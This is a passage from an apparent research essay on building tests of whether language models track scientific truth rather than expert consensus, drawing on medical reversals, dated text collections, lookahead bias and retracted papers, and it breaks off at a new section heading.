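The type of study did matter. Five of the six highly cited studies that had not assigned treatment at random were later contradicted or weakened, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. One of the six followed 48,470 women and reported that hormone therapy after menopause prevented heart disease, but later trials found that it increased the risk. This suggests one way a model could work out a medical truth before the decisive trial. People who choose to take a treatment often differ from those who don't (they may be healthier to begin with, for example), and a good reasoner would have made some allowance for that. But a model could also get these questions right by using the crude rule of doubting every study that wasn't randomised.

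For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad, Vandross and colleagues read 2,044 original articles published from 2001 to 2010 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (journal identified in Medical Xpress, *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits*, 2013). Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice did no better than a lesser alternative in 146 cases (40%) and did better in 138 (38%), and the remaining 79 were inconclusive. Researchers have more reason to run a trial on a practice they already doubt, so the 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole.

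*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and *The Lancet* for 2003 to 2017, and to the *New England Journal* for 2011 to 2017. It found 415 apparent reversals among 3,017 articles on randomised trials. It excluded 19 because a systematic review, which pools the evidence from many studies, contradicted the trial, leaving 396, or 13% of the trials. The total includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which had no established belief to overturn. Without those trials, the share is 396 of 1,644, or 24%, which is closer to the earlier 40%. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices.

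| Count | Where the researchers looked | Claims or established practices examined | Overturned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ioannidis | Highly cited studies, 1990–2003 | 45 | 7 (16%) |
| Prasad and colleagues | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 (40%) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) |

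The longest list contains 396 reversals, but far fewer would make good questions. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109. The other 78 had no review. Some entries rest on little evidence. For example, the trial behind the reversal of zopiclone, a sleeping pill, had 46 participants across three groups.

Some reported reversals are still in dispute. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count regular mammograms for women in their forties as a reversed practice, based on a trial of about 161,000 women. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group (95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher). This result can't rule out a useful benefit, and in 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening every two years from the age of 40. If a test set had listed "no benefit" as the true answer, a model might have lost a point for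 weighing the evidence well.

The lists also include practices that never had a consensus behind them. The researchers called a practice established if doctors or patients used it regularly outside trials, or if guidelines recommended it, and they acknowledge that this definition is broad. It includes the use of wearable fitness trackers for long-term weight loss, which was not settled medical opinion. A tester would have to check the guidelines and reviews for each entry and apply the same rule for dating a consensus as in any other field.

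### Laudan's list and the problem of hindsight

Philosophers have long argued over lists of this kind. Scientific realists hold that the success of our best theories is a reason to think them at least approximately true. Laudan replied with a list of theories that were successful in their day although their central terms referred to nothing real. The list includes phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning; caloric, a fluid supposed to be heat; and the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. Researchers have since used the ether in questions for a model trained on pre-1900 text. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose terms we still think refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

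Many readers take this as what philosophers call the *pessimistic induction*: most successful theories of the past proved false, so our present ones probably will too. If the argument were sound, testers would have reason to doubt their answer key, which comes from today's science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises two objections. It is unclear how to count theories or where the six-to-one ratio comes from, and the argument ignores the possibility that current theories have much better evidence than the old ones had. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, argues that such pessimism, if it has any future, applies to particular fields, such as medical research, and gives no reason to distrust science as a whole. Answer keys also seem best judged field by field, since a current belief about diet and heart disease is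 less safe than the count of 46 chromosomes, which is about as safe as anything in science.

In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi argues that philosophers cherry-pick when they use past failures to argue against scientific realism, because they collect the cases that count against it and ignore those that don't. A tester who builds a test set by searching for famous scientific mistakes does the same thing. The set can't show how often experts are wrong, and it will favour dramatic stories about someone who was later vindicated, which are the cases where a model is most likely to have someone to copy.

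Hindsight also distorts judgments about what was recoverable. The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a related objection to realists, who defend old theories by pointing out that the parts responsible for their success have survived. He argued that realists use present theory to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the success, so the two are bound to match. Similarly, someone who reads the geology of 1930 today is likely to see the matching coastlines as the real evidence and Wegener's figures for Greenland as a forgivable slip. A reader who didn't know the outcome might have given the slip much more weight.

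According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one realist reply is that historians can work out why an old theory succeeded without considering what replaced it. A tester can try to do the same by listing all the evidence on both sides that experts of the time thought important, and only then judging which side it favored. Knowing whether the belief was later overturned will still have some influence on that judgment.

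A random draw limits the bias more. The tester takes a textbook from just before the cutoff, picks statements at random, and only then checks which ones later research overturned. If 2% of the statements have since proved false, the tester must check about 1,000 to find 20 contrast questions, and many of those will turn out not to have been recoverable. But the tester didn't pick them for being good stories, and the draw also produces many beliefs that survived.

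### Beliefs that survived a challenge

If the set contained only overturned beliefs, a model that contradicted experts about everything would get a perfect score. The set therefore also needs *surviving beliefs*, which were the consensus of their period and were challenged, but are still held to be true. Without the requirement that they were challenged, a model could answer correctly based only on the absence of dispute. For example, nobody of any standing in 1920 disputed that the heart pumps blood.

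The conservation of energy is a good example of a belief that survived a challenge. In 1924 Niels Bohr, who had won a Nobel Prize two years earlier, proposed with two colleagues that when light interacts with matter, energy is conserved only on average and not in each individual event. Experiments published in 1925 showed that they were wrong. This case is useful alongside continental drift because a model that simply backed the dissenter with the greater reputation would do badly on the pair. Bohr was among the most admired physicists alive, whereas Wegener, who was right about continental drift, was an outsider to geology.

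Failed discoveries test whether a model accepts new claims too readily. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation he called N-rays, and dozens of scientists reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, but Blondlot kept reporting the same readings. In the 1960s Soviet chemists described polywater, a dense, syrupy form of water found in very thin tubes. Laboratories in several countries studied it before chemists established in the early 1970s that the samples were contaminated. For these questions the cutoff should fall before the error was exposed, in early 1904 for N-rays and 1969 for polywater. Expert opinion was divided at those dates, so both cases are weaker examples of surviving beliefs than the conservation of energy.

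Medicine provides many more controls. Prasad and colleagues found 138 practices that were reaffirmed, in the same journal and decade as the 146 reversals, and each of the 138 was tested in a trial that could have overturned it. A tester would still have to check both groups for firm expert agreement and good evidence.

Suppose a tester has 20 overturned beliefs and 20 surviving ones, and counts how many of each a model rejects. With the success rates from the earlier invented example, and a contrarian model added, typical results would be:

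| Model | Overturned beliefs rejected, of 20 | Surviving beliefs rejected, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth-tracker | 12 | 2 |
| Human-belief simulator | 2 | 2 |
| Contrarian | 12 | 12 |

We can distinguish a model that tracks truth from a contrarian one by comparing how many overturned and surviving beliefs it rejects, but not from the overturned beliefs alone. A model that rejected 14 of the 40 beliefs at random would reject at least 12 overturned beliefs, and therefore at most 2 surviving ones, only about once in 900 tries.

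That calculation assumes that the two groups differ in no other way that the model could detect. If the overturned beliefs came mostly from geology and the surviving ones from physics, a model that tended to reject geologists' claims would appear to track truth. The tester should therefore match the groups by field, date, firmness of agreement and prominence of the challenger. The phrasing of the questions matters too. If every question asks whether the experts' view is correct, a model that tends to answer "no" will appear to be disagreeing with the experts. To tell the two tendencies apart, the tester should ask half the questions the other way round, so that "yes" means disagreeing.

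## Dated collections of text

Checking cases one at a time, as with chromosomes and continental drift, might yield a few dozen contrast questions. A program could produce hundreds by searching a time-indexed corpus, a collection of dated documents, for claims that later documents reverse.

### From documents to questions

Testers need to know when a text was written, but catalogues often record a different date. A library may list an 1890 textbook under 1950 because it holds the reprint, which does little harm. Listing a book under 1890 when an editor added footnotes in 1950 is worse, because the footnotes could contain a correction. A cautious tester gives each document the latest date that any part of it could have.

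The language of an undated document gives some indication of when it was written. Dvorkina (2025), in *Temporal Adaptation Techniques in Diachronic Language Modelling*, further trained several copies of the open language model OLMo, each on English from a different period. She added a small network that sets how much weight each copy gets for a given passage, and those weights predicted the year of publication with high accuracy. But a method like this could easily miss a single modern footnote in an old book.

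The tester then cuts the collection by year. Keeping all text dated t or earlier matches the definition of Eₜ, the evidence in the text at that date. The tester can instead keep only a window of years. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses text from 1976 to 1995, partly to avoid what it calls lookback bias, in which a model blurs together the meanings words had in different periods. In the early 1900s "running a program" meant organising an event, and by the end of the century it meant executing computer code. For contrast questions, though, a window can lose evidence. A window from 1930 to 1950 would leave out Painter's remark, from the early 1920s, that his best cells showed only 46 chromosomes.

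As Evans warned, choosing which old documents to keep can also let in later information. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of financial news about only those firms that survived to a later date. Every article may predate the cutoff, but a model trained on them would overestimate how well small firms do, because the ones that failed are missing.

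Next, a program turns each claim into a record containing a question, the old answer with the date it was asserted, and the new answer with the date of the reversal. For the number of human chromosomes, the record would list 48 in 1923 and 46 in 1956. To test a model with cutoff K, the tester selects every record with K between its two dates, so one collection works for models with many different cutoffs.

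The extraction is difficult because the program has to recognise that two documents answer the same question, even if their wording differs, and distinguish a reversal from an ordinary disagreement. Both tasks are much easier when the same organisation answers the same question every few years.

### Medical reviews that changed their conclusions

Cochrane, an international organisation, produces systematic reviews of medical evidence and updates many of them as new trials appear. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. The language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote each review's stated objective as a question and labelled its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, contains 16,501 questions with answers. In a random sample of 100, two annotators judged 95%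 of the questions and 92% of the labels correct.

Of these reviews, 4,379 covered 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict changed on 512 of those questions, which form a second set, MedChangeQA. The annotators checked and corrected its labels by hand. In 2011, for example, reviewers wanted better trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2019, they concluded that the drugs may help, though perhaps only a little.

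That example is a change from uncertainty to an answer, so nobody's belief was overturned. The published totals for the old and new labels are enough to work out how many of the 512 changes were of each kind:

| Change of verdict | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| From "not enough information" to "supported" or "refuted" | 237 |
| From "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" | 160 |
| Directly between "supported" and "refuted" | 115 |

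Only the 115 direct reversals look like contrast questions. A tester would still have to check whether doctors at the time agreed with the old conclusion, because a Cochrane review records the judgment of one team.

A more serious weakness of these reversals is that the truth probably could not have been inferred from the evidence available at the time. Cochrane's reviewers try to find all the relevant trials and weigh them fairly. When they reverse a verdict, it is most likely because new trials came in, so the old verdict was probably the best reading of the old evidence. A model that tracks truth and has the same cutoff would then give the same wrong answer as the reviewers. A less careful source, such as a textbook that ignored half the evidence, would be better for finding errors that a good reasoner could have avoided.

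Vladika and colleagues asked eight models the MedChangeQA questions without giving them any documents. The models gave the outdated label in 32% to 41% of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the models rely on outdated knowledge. But a model that picked one of the three labels at random would give the outdated one a third of the time, so most of these figures are only slightly worse than guessing. The models also scored about as well as guessing on the new labels. Llama 3.3 had the strongest result, matching the new labels clearly better than the old ones.

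There is better evidence about why old answers might persist. OLMo's developers published its training text, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often each review's title appears in it. Older reviews appear more often, presumably because other writers have had longer to mention them. A model that gives the conclusion most common in its training text would therefore lean towards the older one, as a simulator of human belief might. But these models had training cutoffs around 2023, after most of the corrections, so the experiment tests which of two published answers a model repeats. *MedREQAL* (2024), which describes a forerunner of the set, reports a similar case in which a model cited a 2016 review that had found too little evidence, although the 2023 update had reached a positive verdict.

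Clinical guidelines are another source, and they record consensus better because panels of experts write them to tell other doctors what to do. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents ChronoEvo, a set of 1,709 changes found by comparing successive versions of guidelines in 275 series. The largest group is 541 added recommendations, and many of the other changes adjust a dose, a threshold or the group of patients who should get a treatment. The changes closest to overturned beliefs are replacements, where new guidance displaces the old.

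Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, then assessed the recommendation each model wrote. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, recognised the change in 94.5% of cases and fully incorporated it in 41.1%. Because the models were given the correct answer, the study tested reading and can't show whether a model would have reached the new guidance by itself. The results do suggest a problem for scoring, because about one in twenty of Qwen3-4B's answers overall mixed old and new advice. A tester who allows only "old answer" and "new answer" would have to put those in one category or the other.

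Outside medicine, *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) describes a dataset of dated claims from ten fields, including computer science, biology and political science. The dataset covers 5,148 groups of three papers on the same topic. In each group, the first paper appeared at least three months before the tested model's cutoff, the second at least three months after it, and the third after a later date that stands for the future. For each paper, GPT-4o wrote one claim that the paper supports and one that it doesn't, which gave 15,444 claims of each kind.

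The developers trained two models on the middle papers, or put those papers in the prompt, and tested whether the models could then judge or produce claims from the "future" papers. They counted a claim as a success if the model was unsure of it before the update and both confident and correct afterwards. In computer science, the best method achieved this for 37.7% of the claims. The three-month gaps on both sides of the cutoff are a good precaution because stated cutoffs are unreliable. But GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and experts may never have believed them. Simulating expert opinion therefore wouldn't lead a model to prefer them, so right answers here can't show whether the model tracks truth or expert opinion.

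### Truths in old text that nobody had stated

A collection of reversals can show that experts changed their minds, but not that the earlier text already supported the right answer. The clearest evidence that it did comes from discoveries that somebody made, or could have made, by combining published material.

Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil (A) and Raynaud's phenomenon (C) followed a pattern: one set of articles connects A with B, another connects B with C, and no article connects A with C. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clump together, and blood vessels that constrict too readily, and articles on fish oil reported that it reduced all three. A program can look for this pattern by listing the terms that two literatures share and checking that the literatures don't cite each other.

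Thousands of pairs of topics share terms like these, and most of the connections lead to no discovery. Swanson later linked magnesium with migraine in the same way, but a tester can't estimate from two well-chosen successes how often such an inference would be right.

A study of materials science gives something closer to a rate. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues worked with about 3.3 million abstracts. They gave each word an embedding, a list of 200 numbers, and adjusted the numbers so that words used in similar contexts ended up with similar lists. They measured how close two words were by the cosine of the angle between their lists, u and v:

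similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

They ranked materials by how close their names were to the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. A material could rank highly without appearing beside that word if chemists had described it in the same terms as known thermoelectrics.

To test the method on past discoveries, they trained separate embeddings on the abstracts published up to each of a series of years, starting in 2001. For each year, they took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Within five years, researchers studied these about eight times as often as randomly chosen unstudied materials. CuGaTe₂, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, reached the top five about four years before researchers first reported, in 2012, that it was a good thermoelectric.

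The eightfold figure depends on a weak comparison, since many materials in the abstracts could never be thermoelectrics. The advantage fell to about threefold when the comparison included only materials with a band gap, a basic electronic property that useful thermoelectrics need. The measure of success is also a record of what scientists chose to study, so a method that predicted their interests would do well whether or not the materials worked. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans later found that such predictions became much more accurate when the method also took account of which topics researchers already worked on, as we'd expect if part of the score comes from predicting what scientists will study. Tshitoyan and colleagues did one check that doesn't depend on scientists' interests. They calculated from physics how well their top ten current predictions should perform, and the average was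 better than that of the known thermoelectrics.

Larger language models can make similar predictions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) studies how this ability depends on *monofacts*, facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It starts from an old statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate. If 1,000 bird sightings include 50 species that appear only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%. Similarly, a body of text with many monofacts probably omits many true statements, and a model whose probabilities match that text should give some probability to statements absent from it.

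Some of those unseen statements are discoveries and others are hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model makes up. The paper considers a *frontier* of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling. If each has a probability between α and β of being true, then

α/(1 − α) ≤ expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations ≤ β/(1 − β)

If each candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one hallucination for each discovery, or nine if the chance is one in ten. A model that reaches unpublished truths will therefore also make confident mistakes, and a tester who reports only the cases where it was right and the experts were wrong will overstate its judgment.

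To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on the November 2024 version of a materials database, then tested them on chemical formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models received the elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with its composition hidden, and had to name the exact formula. The researchers varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once from 0% to 100%. In a similar task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three cell types.

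In both tasks, the models made more correct discoveries as the share of monofacts rose. In the materials task, this held even when the number of different element combinations stayed fixed, so greater variety in the data doesn't explain the increase. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the same training data three or five times. On held-out materials from the November 2024 version, hallucinations increased along with discoveries, as the theory predicts.

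The dates give reasonable but incomplete protection against copying. Both models had cutoffs in mid-2024, but a formula new to the database may have appeared in a journal earlier. In a second stage of training, the researchers used written reasoning from Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model that could have read about the test materials. The trend already held before that stage, so the reasoning can't be its main cause.

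Together these studies make it plausible that old text contains truths nobody has stated, and that a program can find some of them. But these discoveries did not require experts to have been wrong. Chemists in 2008 had no firm belief that CuGaTe₂ was a poor thermoelectric, and doctors in 1985 had no firm belief about fish oil. When experts firmly believe something false, thousands of documents repeat it, and a method that learns from which words occur together may well learn the error too.

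### Telling a current model what year it is

Training a model only on old text costs money and usually produces a weaker model. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1980 is much cheaper, but the answers can show *lookahead bias*, apparent foresight that comes from training on text about the outcome. In Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment, such an instruction closed only about half the gap in accuracy, and other researchers have measured how much later knowledge still affects the answers.

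Sarkar and Vafa define the bias by splitting an outcome into the part that someone could have predicted at the time and a remainder, ε, that nobody could. A forecast has lookahead bias if

Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0

A language model's forecasts can rise and fall with something that was unpredictable at the time. To test for this, researchers gave Llama 2 the opening remarks from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. Although the prompt told the model to consider only information up to the call, 6.8% of its answers mentioned "COVID-19", a name that didn't yet exist. Without that instruction, 12.2% did. The model also picked the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives 70% to 80% of the time, although political scientists usually treat such results as close to chance.

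Scientific questions, such as the chromosome count, allow the same kind of check. Questions whose answers can't be recovered from the collection are good for detecting leaks of later text, but they can't identify a model that tracks truth.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, explain why no wording of the prompt can be relied on to make a model answer as if it knew only the text available up to an earlier date. The tester wants the answer that the model would give if the same training had used only text up to that date. An instruction changes the prompt, but the answer still comes from a model that was trained on text up to its real cutoff. A correct answer could then come from skill or from memory, and the tester can't tell which from the output alone.

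Researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters after. For quarters past its actual training cutoff in October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. The last figure covers few quarters, but a skilled forecaster would be unlikely to do so much worse on them.

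Prompts work better when the question asks directly for the thing the model should ignore. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, prompted three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers correctly on about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who is president, and 70.0% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but on only 19.2% of questions where the later event mattered just as a cause. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Knowledge of scientific corrections probably affects answers in this indirect way too. A model might avoid naming *Helicobacter* when asked about 1980 and still give advice about ulcers that only makes sense if an infection causes them.

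Better prompts help, but not enough. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff in a short sentence and then recall a relevant fact from before it. This raised GPT-4o's success on a version of the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The correct answer was always no. Success rose from 72.0% to 89.5%, so even with the best prompt the model failed in about one case in ten, even though the questions named the events.

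It isn't clear whether more reasoning makes the problem better or worse. Gao and colleagues found that two models trained to reason succeeded on 48% to 72% of the indirect questions, compared with 13% to 20% for two ordinary models. But when Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success on the indirect questions fell to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. Li and colleagues also found a larger gap in models trained to reason.

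Even a prompt that reliably made a model answer as of a past date wouldn't give the tester what they need. If someone asks a model what causes stomach ulcers "as of 1980", the cooperative answer is stress and excess acid, because that is what doctors believed. A truth-tracker that knows some history would give that answer, and so would a human-belief simulator. The period's error in the reply therefore shows only that the model followed the instruction to simulate the period. The tester needs B(E₁₉₈₀), the conclusion that the evidence of 1980 best supports. To work that out, a model that has read the later experiments would have to ignore everything it knows about what was discovered after 1980, which historians also find hard.

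### Training with date labels

Developers can train a model further on old text instead of relying on a prompt. They can also attach a date to each document, so that the model learns how text from 1910 differs from text from 2010. Dvorkina tried several kinds of label when she trained OLMo further on historical English, including special time markers and plain years. The labels had little effect on how well the model predicted the text. She also trained separate copies for different periods, which did better, but every copy started from a model that had already been trained on modern text.

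She didn't measure lookahead bias, but there is good reason to expect it to persist. A label for 1950 is useful in training because it helps the model predict what people wrote in 1950, including their mistakes. If those writers answered a question, a well-trained model will give their answer, which is the period consensus. If they never addressed it, the model can draw only on its general picture of the world, which text from every year has shaped. In both cases, the model doesn't reach its answer by weighing the evidence of 1950.

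In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested both shortcuts on the period before the First World War. They chose 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus but which comes from a lack of vitamin B1. They wrote questions that the passages would answer and gave the questions to GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and copies of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained further on the other passages.

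Expert readers judged 64% of GPT-4o's answers and 80% of the retrained copies' answers plausible for 1914. Depending on the model, up to 20% of answers revealed that they were written later by remarking that something was not yet known in 1914. In a harder test, different experts tried to pick out the real passage when it was shown beside three model answers. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the retrained copies' answer 30% of the time, so further training helped a good deal but left differences that people could still see.

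A contrast question also requires more than sounding right for the period. A retrained model that attributes beriberi to a fungus has learned to write like an author of 1910, but it still retains whatever it learned about vitamins from its earlier training. By 1910, the Dutch physician Christiaan Eijkman had shown that chickens fed polished rice developed a similar disease and recovered on unpolished rice. If the model mentioned diet, a tester couldn't tell whether it had reasoned from Eijkman's experiments or repeated later textbooks.

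### Measuring how much has leaked

One way to look for leaks is to give the model only a name and a date. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a query that names a company and a day, asks what the model recalls about them, and allows the answer "unknown". A model that had read nothing about that day should answer "unknown", so a confident and correct answer suggests memory. For science, the tester could name a topic and a year and ask whether expert opinion changed afterwards. A poor score wouldn't rule out a leak, because a different prompt might bring out what the first one missed, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out.

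A comparison between models gives an estimate of the size of the bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) uses news headlines and later stock returns. Let s_f be the prediction from a model whose training stopped before the year in question, and s_b the prediction from a later model in the same family. The test fits

return = β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + other terms

where the other terms allow for differences between firms and dates, and for chance. If β₂ is clearly above zero, the later model's predictions contain useful information that the earlier model's lack, and the extra text it has read is the obvious source.

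With contrast questions, the tester can count the ones that the later model gets right and the earlier one gets wrong. The two models should be about the same size, since a larger one might do better just because it reasons better. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends matching sizes in this way for its own models, one of which learned only from text up to 1999, and suggests comparing them with small modern chatbots such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

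## Retracted and unreplicated findings

A program that looks for overturned beliefs in a dated collection has to recognise when one document contradicts another. Sometimes a journal does this work by retracting an article. The article usually stays online, but the journal marks it as withdrawn and publishes a dated notice, normally with a reason. Authors can ask for a retraction, and editors can retract an article even if its authors object.

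### Withdrawn papers, true claims

Journals retract papers for honest mistakes and for invented data. They also retract them for plagiarism, faked peer review, missing ethical approval and duplicate publication, which have little to do with whether the claim is true. A plagiarised claim is as likely to be true as the original. Many recent retractions involve paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made articles to researchers who need publications. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) report in *Pub-Guard-LLM* that Hindawi's journals retracted about 8,000 such papers in 2023. The evidence in those papers is unreliable, but some of their claims may well be true.

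A claim can turn out to be true even when the data first published for it were fabricated. In 2006 the journal *Science* retracted two papers in which the South Korean researcher Hwang Woo-suk and his team reported making stem cells from cloned human embryos, because the team had fabricated its results. In 2013 a group in Oregon made such cells. A tester who had taken the retraction as proof that this couldn't be done would have marked a model wrong for saying that it could.

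Journals also leave most false claims unretracted. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counted 1,657 retracted research articles for 2024 in the Scopus database, against 3,035,375 published ones, or about one in 1,800. More retractions will follow as problems are found, but when researchers repeat published studies in psychology and related fields, around half of the findings do not replicate.

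### From a retraction to a contrast question

To draw contrast questions from retractions, a tester first has to read the notices and keep only papers withdrawn because the result was wrong. A good example is a 2019 paper on enzymes that build ring-shaped molecules called lactams. The Nobel laureate Frances Arnold and her coauthors retracted it in January 2020 because the enzymes did not work as reported. But the paper was only about eight months old, so most chemists had hardly had time to form a view of it.

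A retracted finding is useful for this test only if experts widely accepted the claim before the retraction. Many retracted findings, including famous ones, don't meet this condition. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, long after most experts had rejected the link. A model that only simulated expert beliefs would have answered correctly years before the retraction.

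The model's knowledge cutoff must also come before the retraction, and preferably before any public doubts. *Nature* retracted an influential 2006 paper on Alzheimer's disease in June 2024, but *Science* had already reported suspicions about its images in July 2022. The training data for a model with a 2023 cutoff could therefore include those suspicions, but not the retraction notice.

The tester should then match each remaining claim with one from an unretracted paper in the same field and year, with a similar number of citations. Otherwise, a model could score well by rejecting claims from little-cited papers. The tester should count citations up to the model's cutoff, because a retraction affects how often people cite a paper afterwards. The question should be about the claim itself, such as whether a given enzyme makes a given molecule, and leave out the paper's title and authors.

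Suppose a tester has 40 such pairs. The model treats both claims alike in 20 of them, which gives no evidence that it can tell the claims apart. In the other 20, it rejects the retracted claim and accepts its partner 15 times, and does the reverse 5 times. A model that couldn't tell the claims apart would do at least this well on the second 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The tester would still need to rule out other differences within the pairs, such as sample size.

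### What models remember about retractions

In the most direct experiment on language models and retracted papers, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) instead asked three models whether particular articles had been retracted. He started with a list kept by Retraction Watch, an organisation that tracks problem papers, and took the 250 articles that had drawn the most attention on social media. Of these, 217 had abstracts. Journals had retracted 173 of the 217, including 161 before October 2023.

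Thelwall chose those 161 articles for their prominence, to make the task as easy as possible. The three models ran offline, but their training data extended to mid-2024 or later, so it could have included information about every retraction. In each prompt, Thelwall gave a title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted, why, and what the notice said.

| Model | Called retracted, of 161 | Not recognised as retracted |
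| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B (DeepSeek) | 19 (12%) | 88% |

For comparison, he asked about 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. When the models saw only titles and abstracts, they made a total of 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. With the full text, they made 55 false claims and gave 48,977 correct answers, but in another 46,968 cases they gave no answer or ignored the required format.

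The models rarely called an article retracted, but they were much more likely to do so when it had been. All three recognised the same 14 retractions, whereas about 0.5 would be expected if their answers were independent. Thelwall attributes this agreement to something the models learned from their training data, which probably overlapped.

The models often named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number, and the reasons they gave for retractions were usually partly or completely wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a *Nature* paper on superconductivity near room temperature to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility. The retraction notice cited inaccurate accounts of the materials, measurements and data processing, along with concerns about the electrical resistance data.

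These results mainly reflect memory. A truth-tracker and a human-belief simulator would both answer that a paper had been retracted if they recalled the notice. Without that memory, either should normally answer no, even if it treated the paper's claim as false, because retractions are rare. At a rate of one in 1,800, even if half of all published claims were false and every retraction fell among them, a false claim would have only about a 1 in 900 chance of having been retracted.

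The models' explanations also suggest that they weren't judging the claims. When they answered no, they often explained that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction. The comparison set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models identified these as retracted in eight of nine answers, but doing so required only reading the label.

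Thelwall then asked the models to look for "clear errors" in the methods of the comparison articles. Gemma 3 reported errors in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS did so in at least 89% in six of the eight. He checked 30 articles by hand and found two with plausible errors, although the issues were too complex for him to be sure. A model that reports errors in nearly every article can't be used to identify the bad ones. Thelwall ran this test only on the comparison articles, so it doesn't show whether the models would have found more errors in the retracted ones.

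### Detectors that read reputations

Developers can do better by training a model to spot retractions. Chen and colleagues collected 12,192 biomedical articles from 2000 to 2025, labelled as retracted or not in the PubMed database, and used 10,000 of them to train Llama 3.1, a small open model. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged articles that were retracted with the share of retracted articles that the model flagged. The trained model averaged 76.2 out of 100 across a general test set and articles about four cancers kept out of training. Llama 3.1 without this training averaged 36.6.

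The detector uses each article's title and abstract, and its predictions improved when it also used ratings of how well known the authors, institution and journal are. These ratings may help an editor find paper-mill products, but an author's obscurity doesn't make a claim false. A detector can predict retractions well without assessing whether the claims are true. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) similarly warns against treating checks on a paper's integrity, such as a search for fake citations, as judgments of its science.

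The detector also explains its verdicts, but the explanations are poor evidence of how it reached them. It learned from examples written by a larger model. For each retracted article, the developers instructed that model to make a firm case for withdrawal, so it wrote reasons for a verdict it had already been given.

### When a finding fails to replicate

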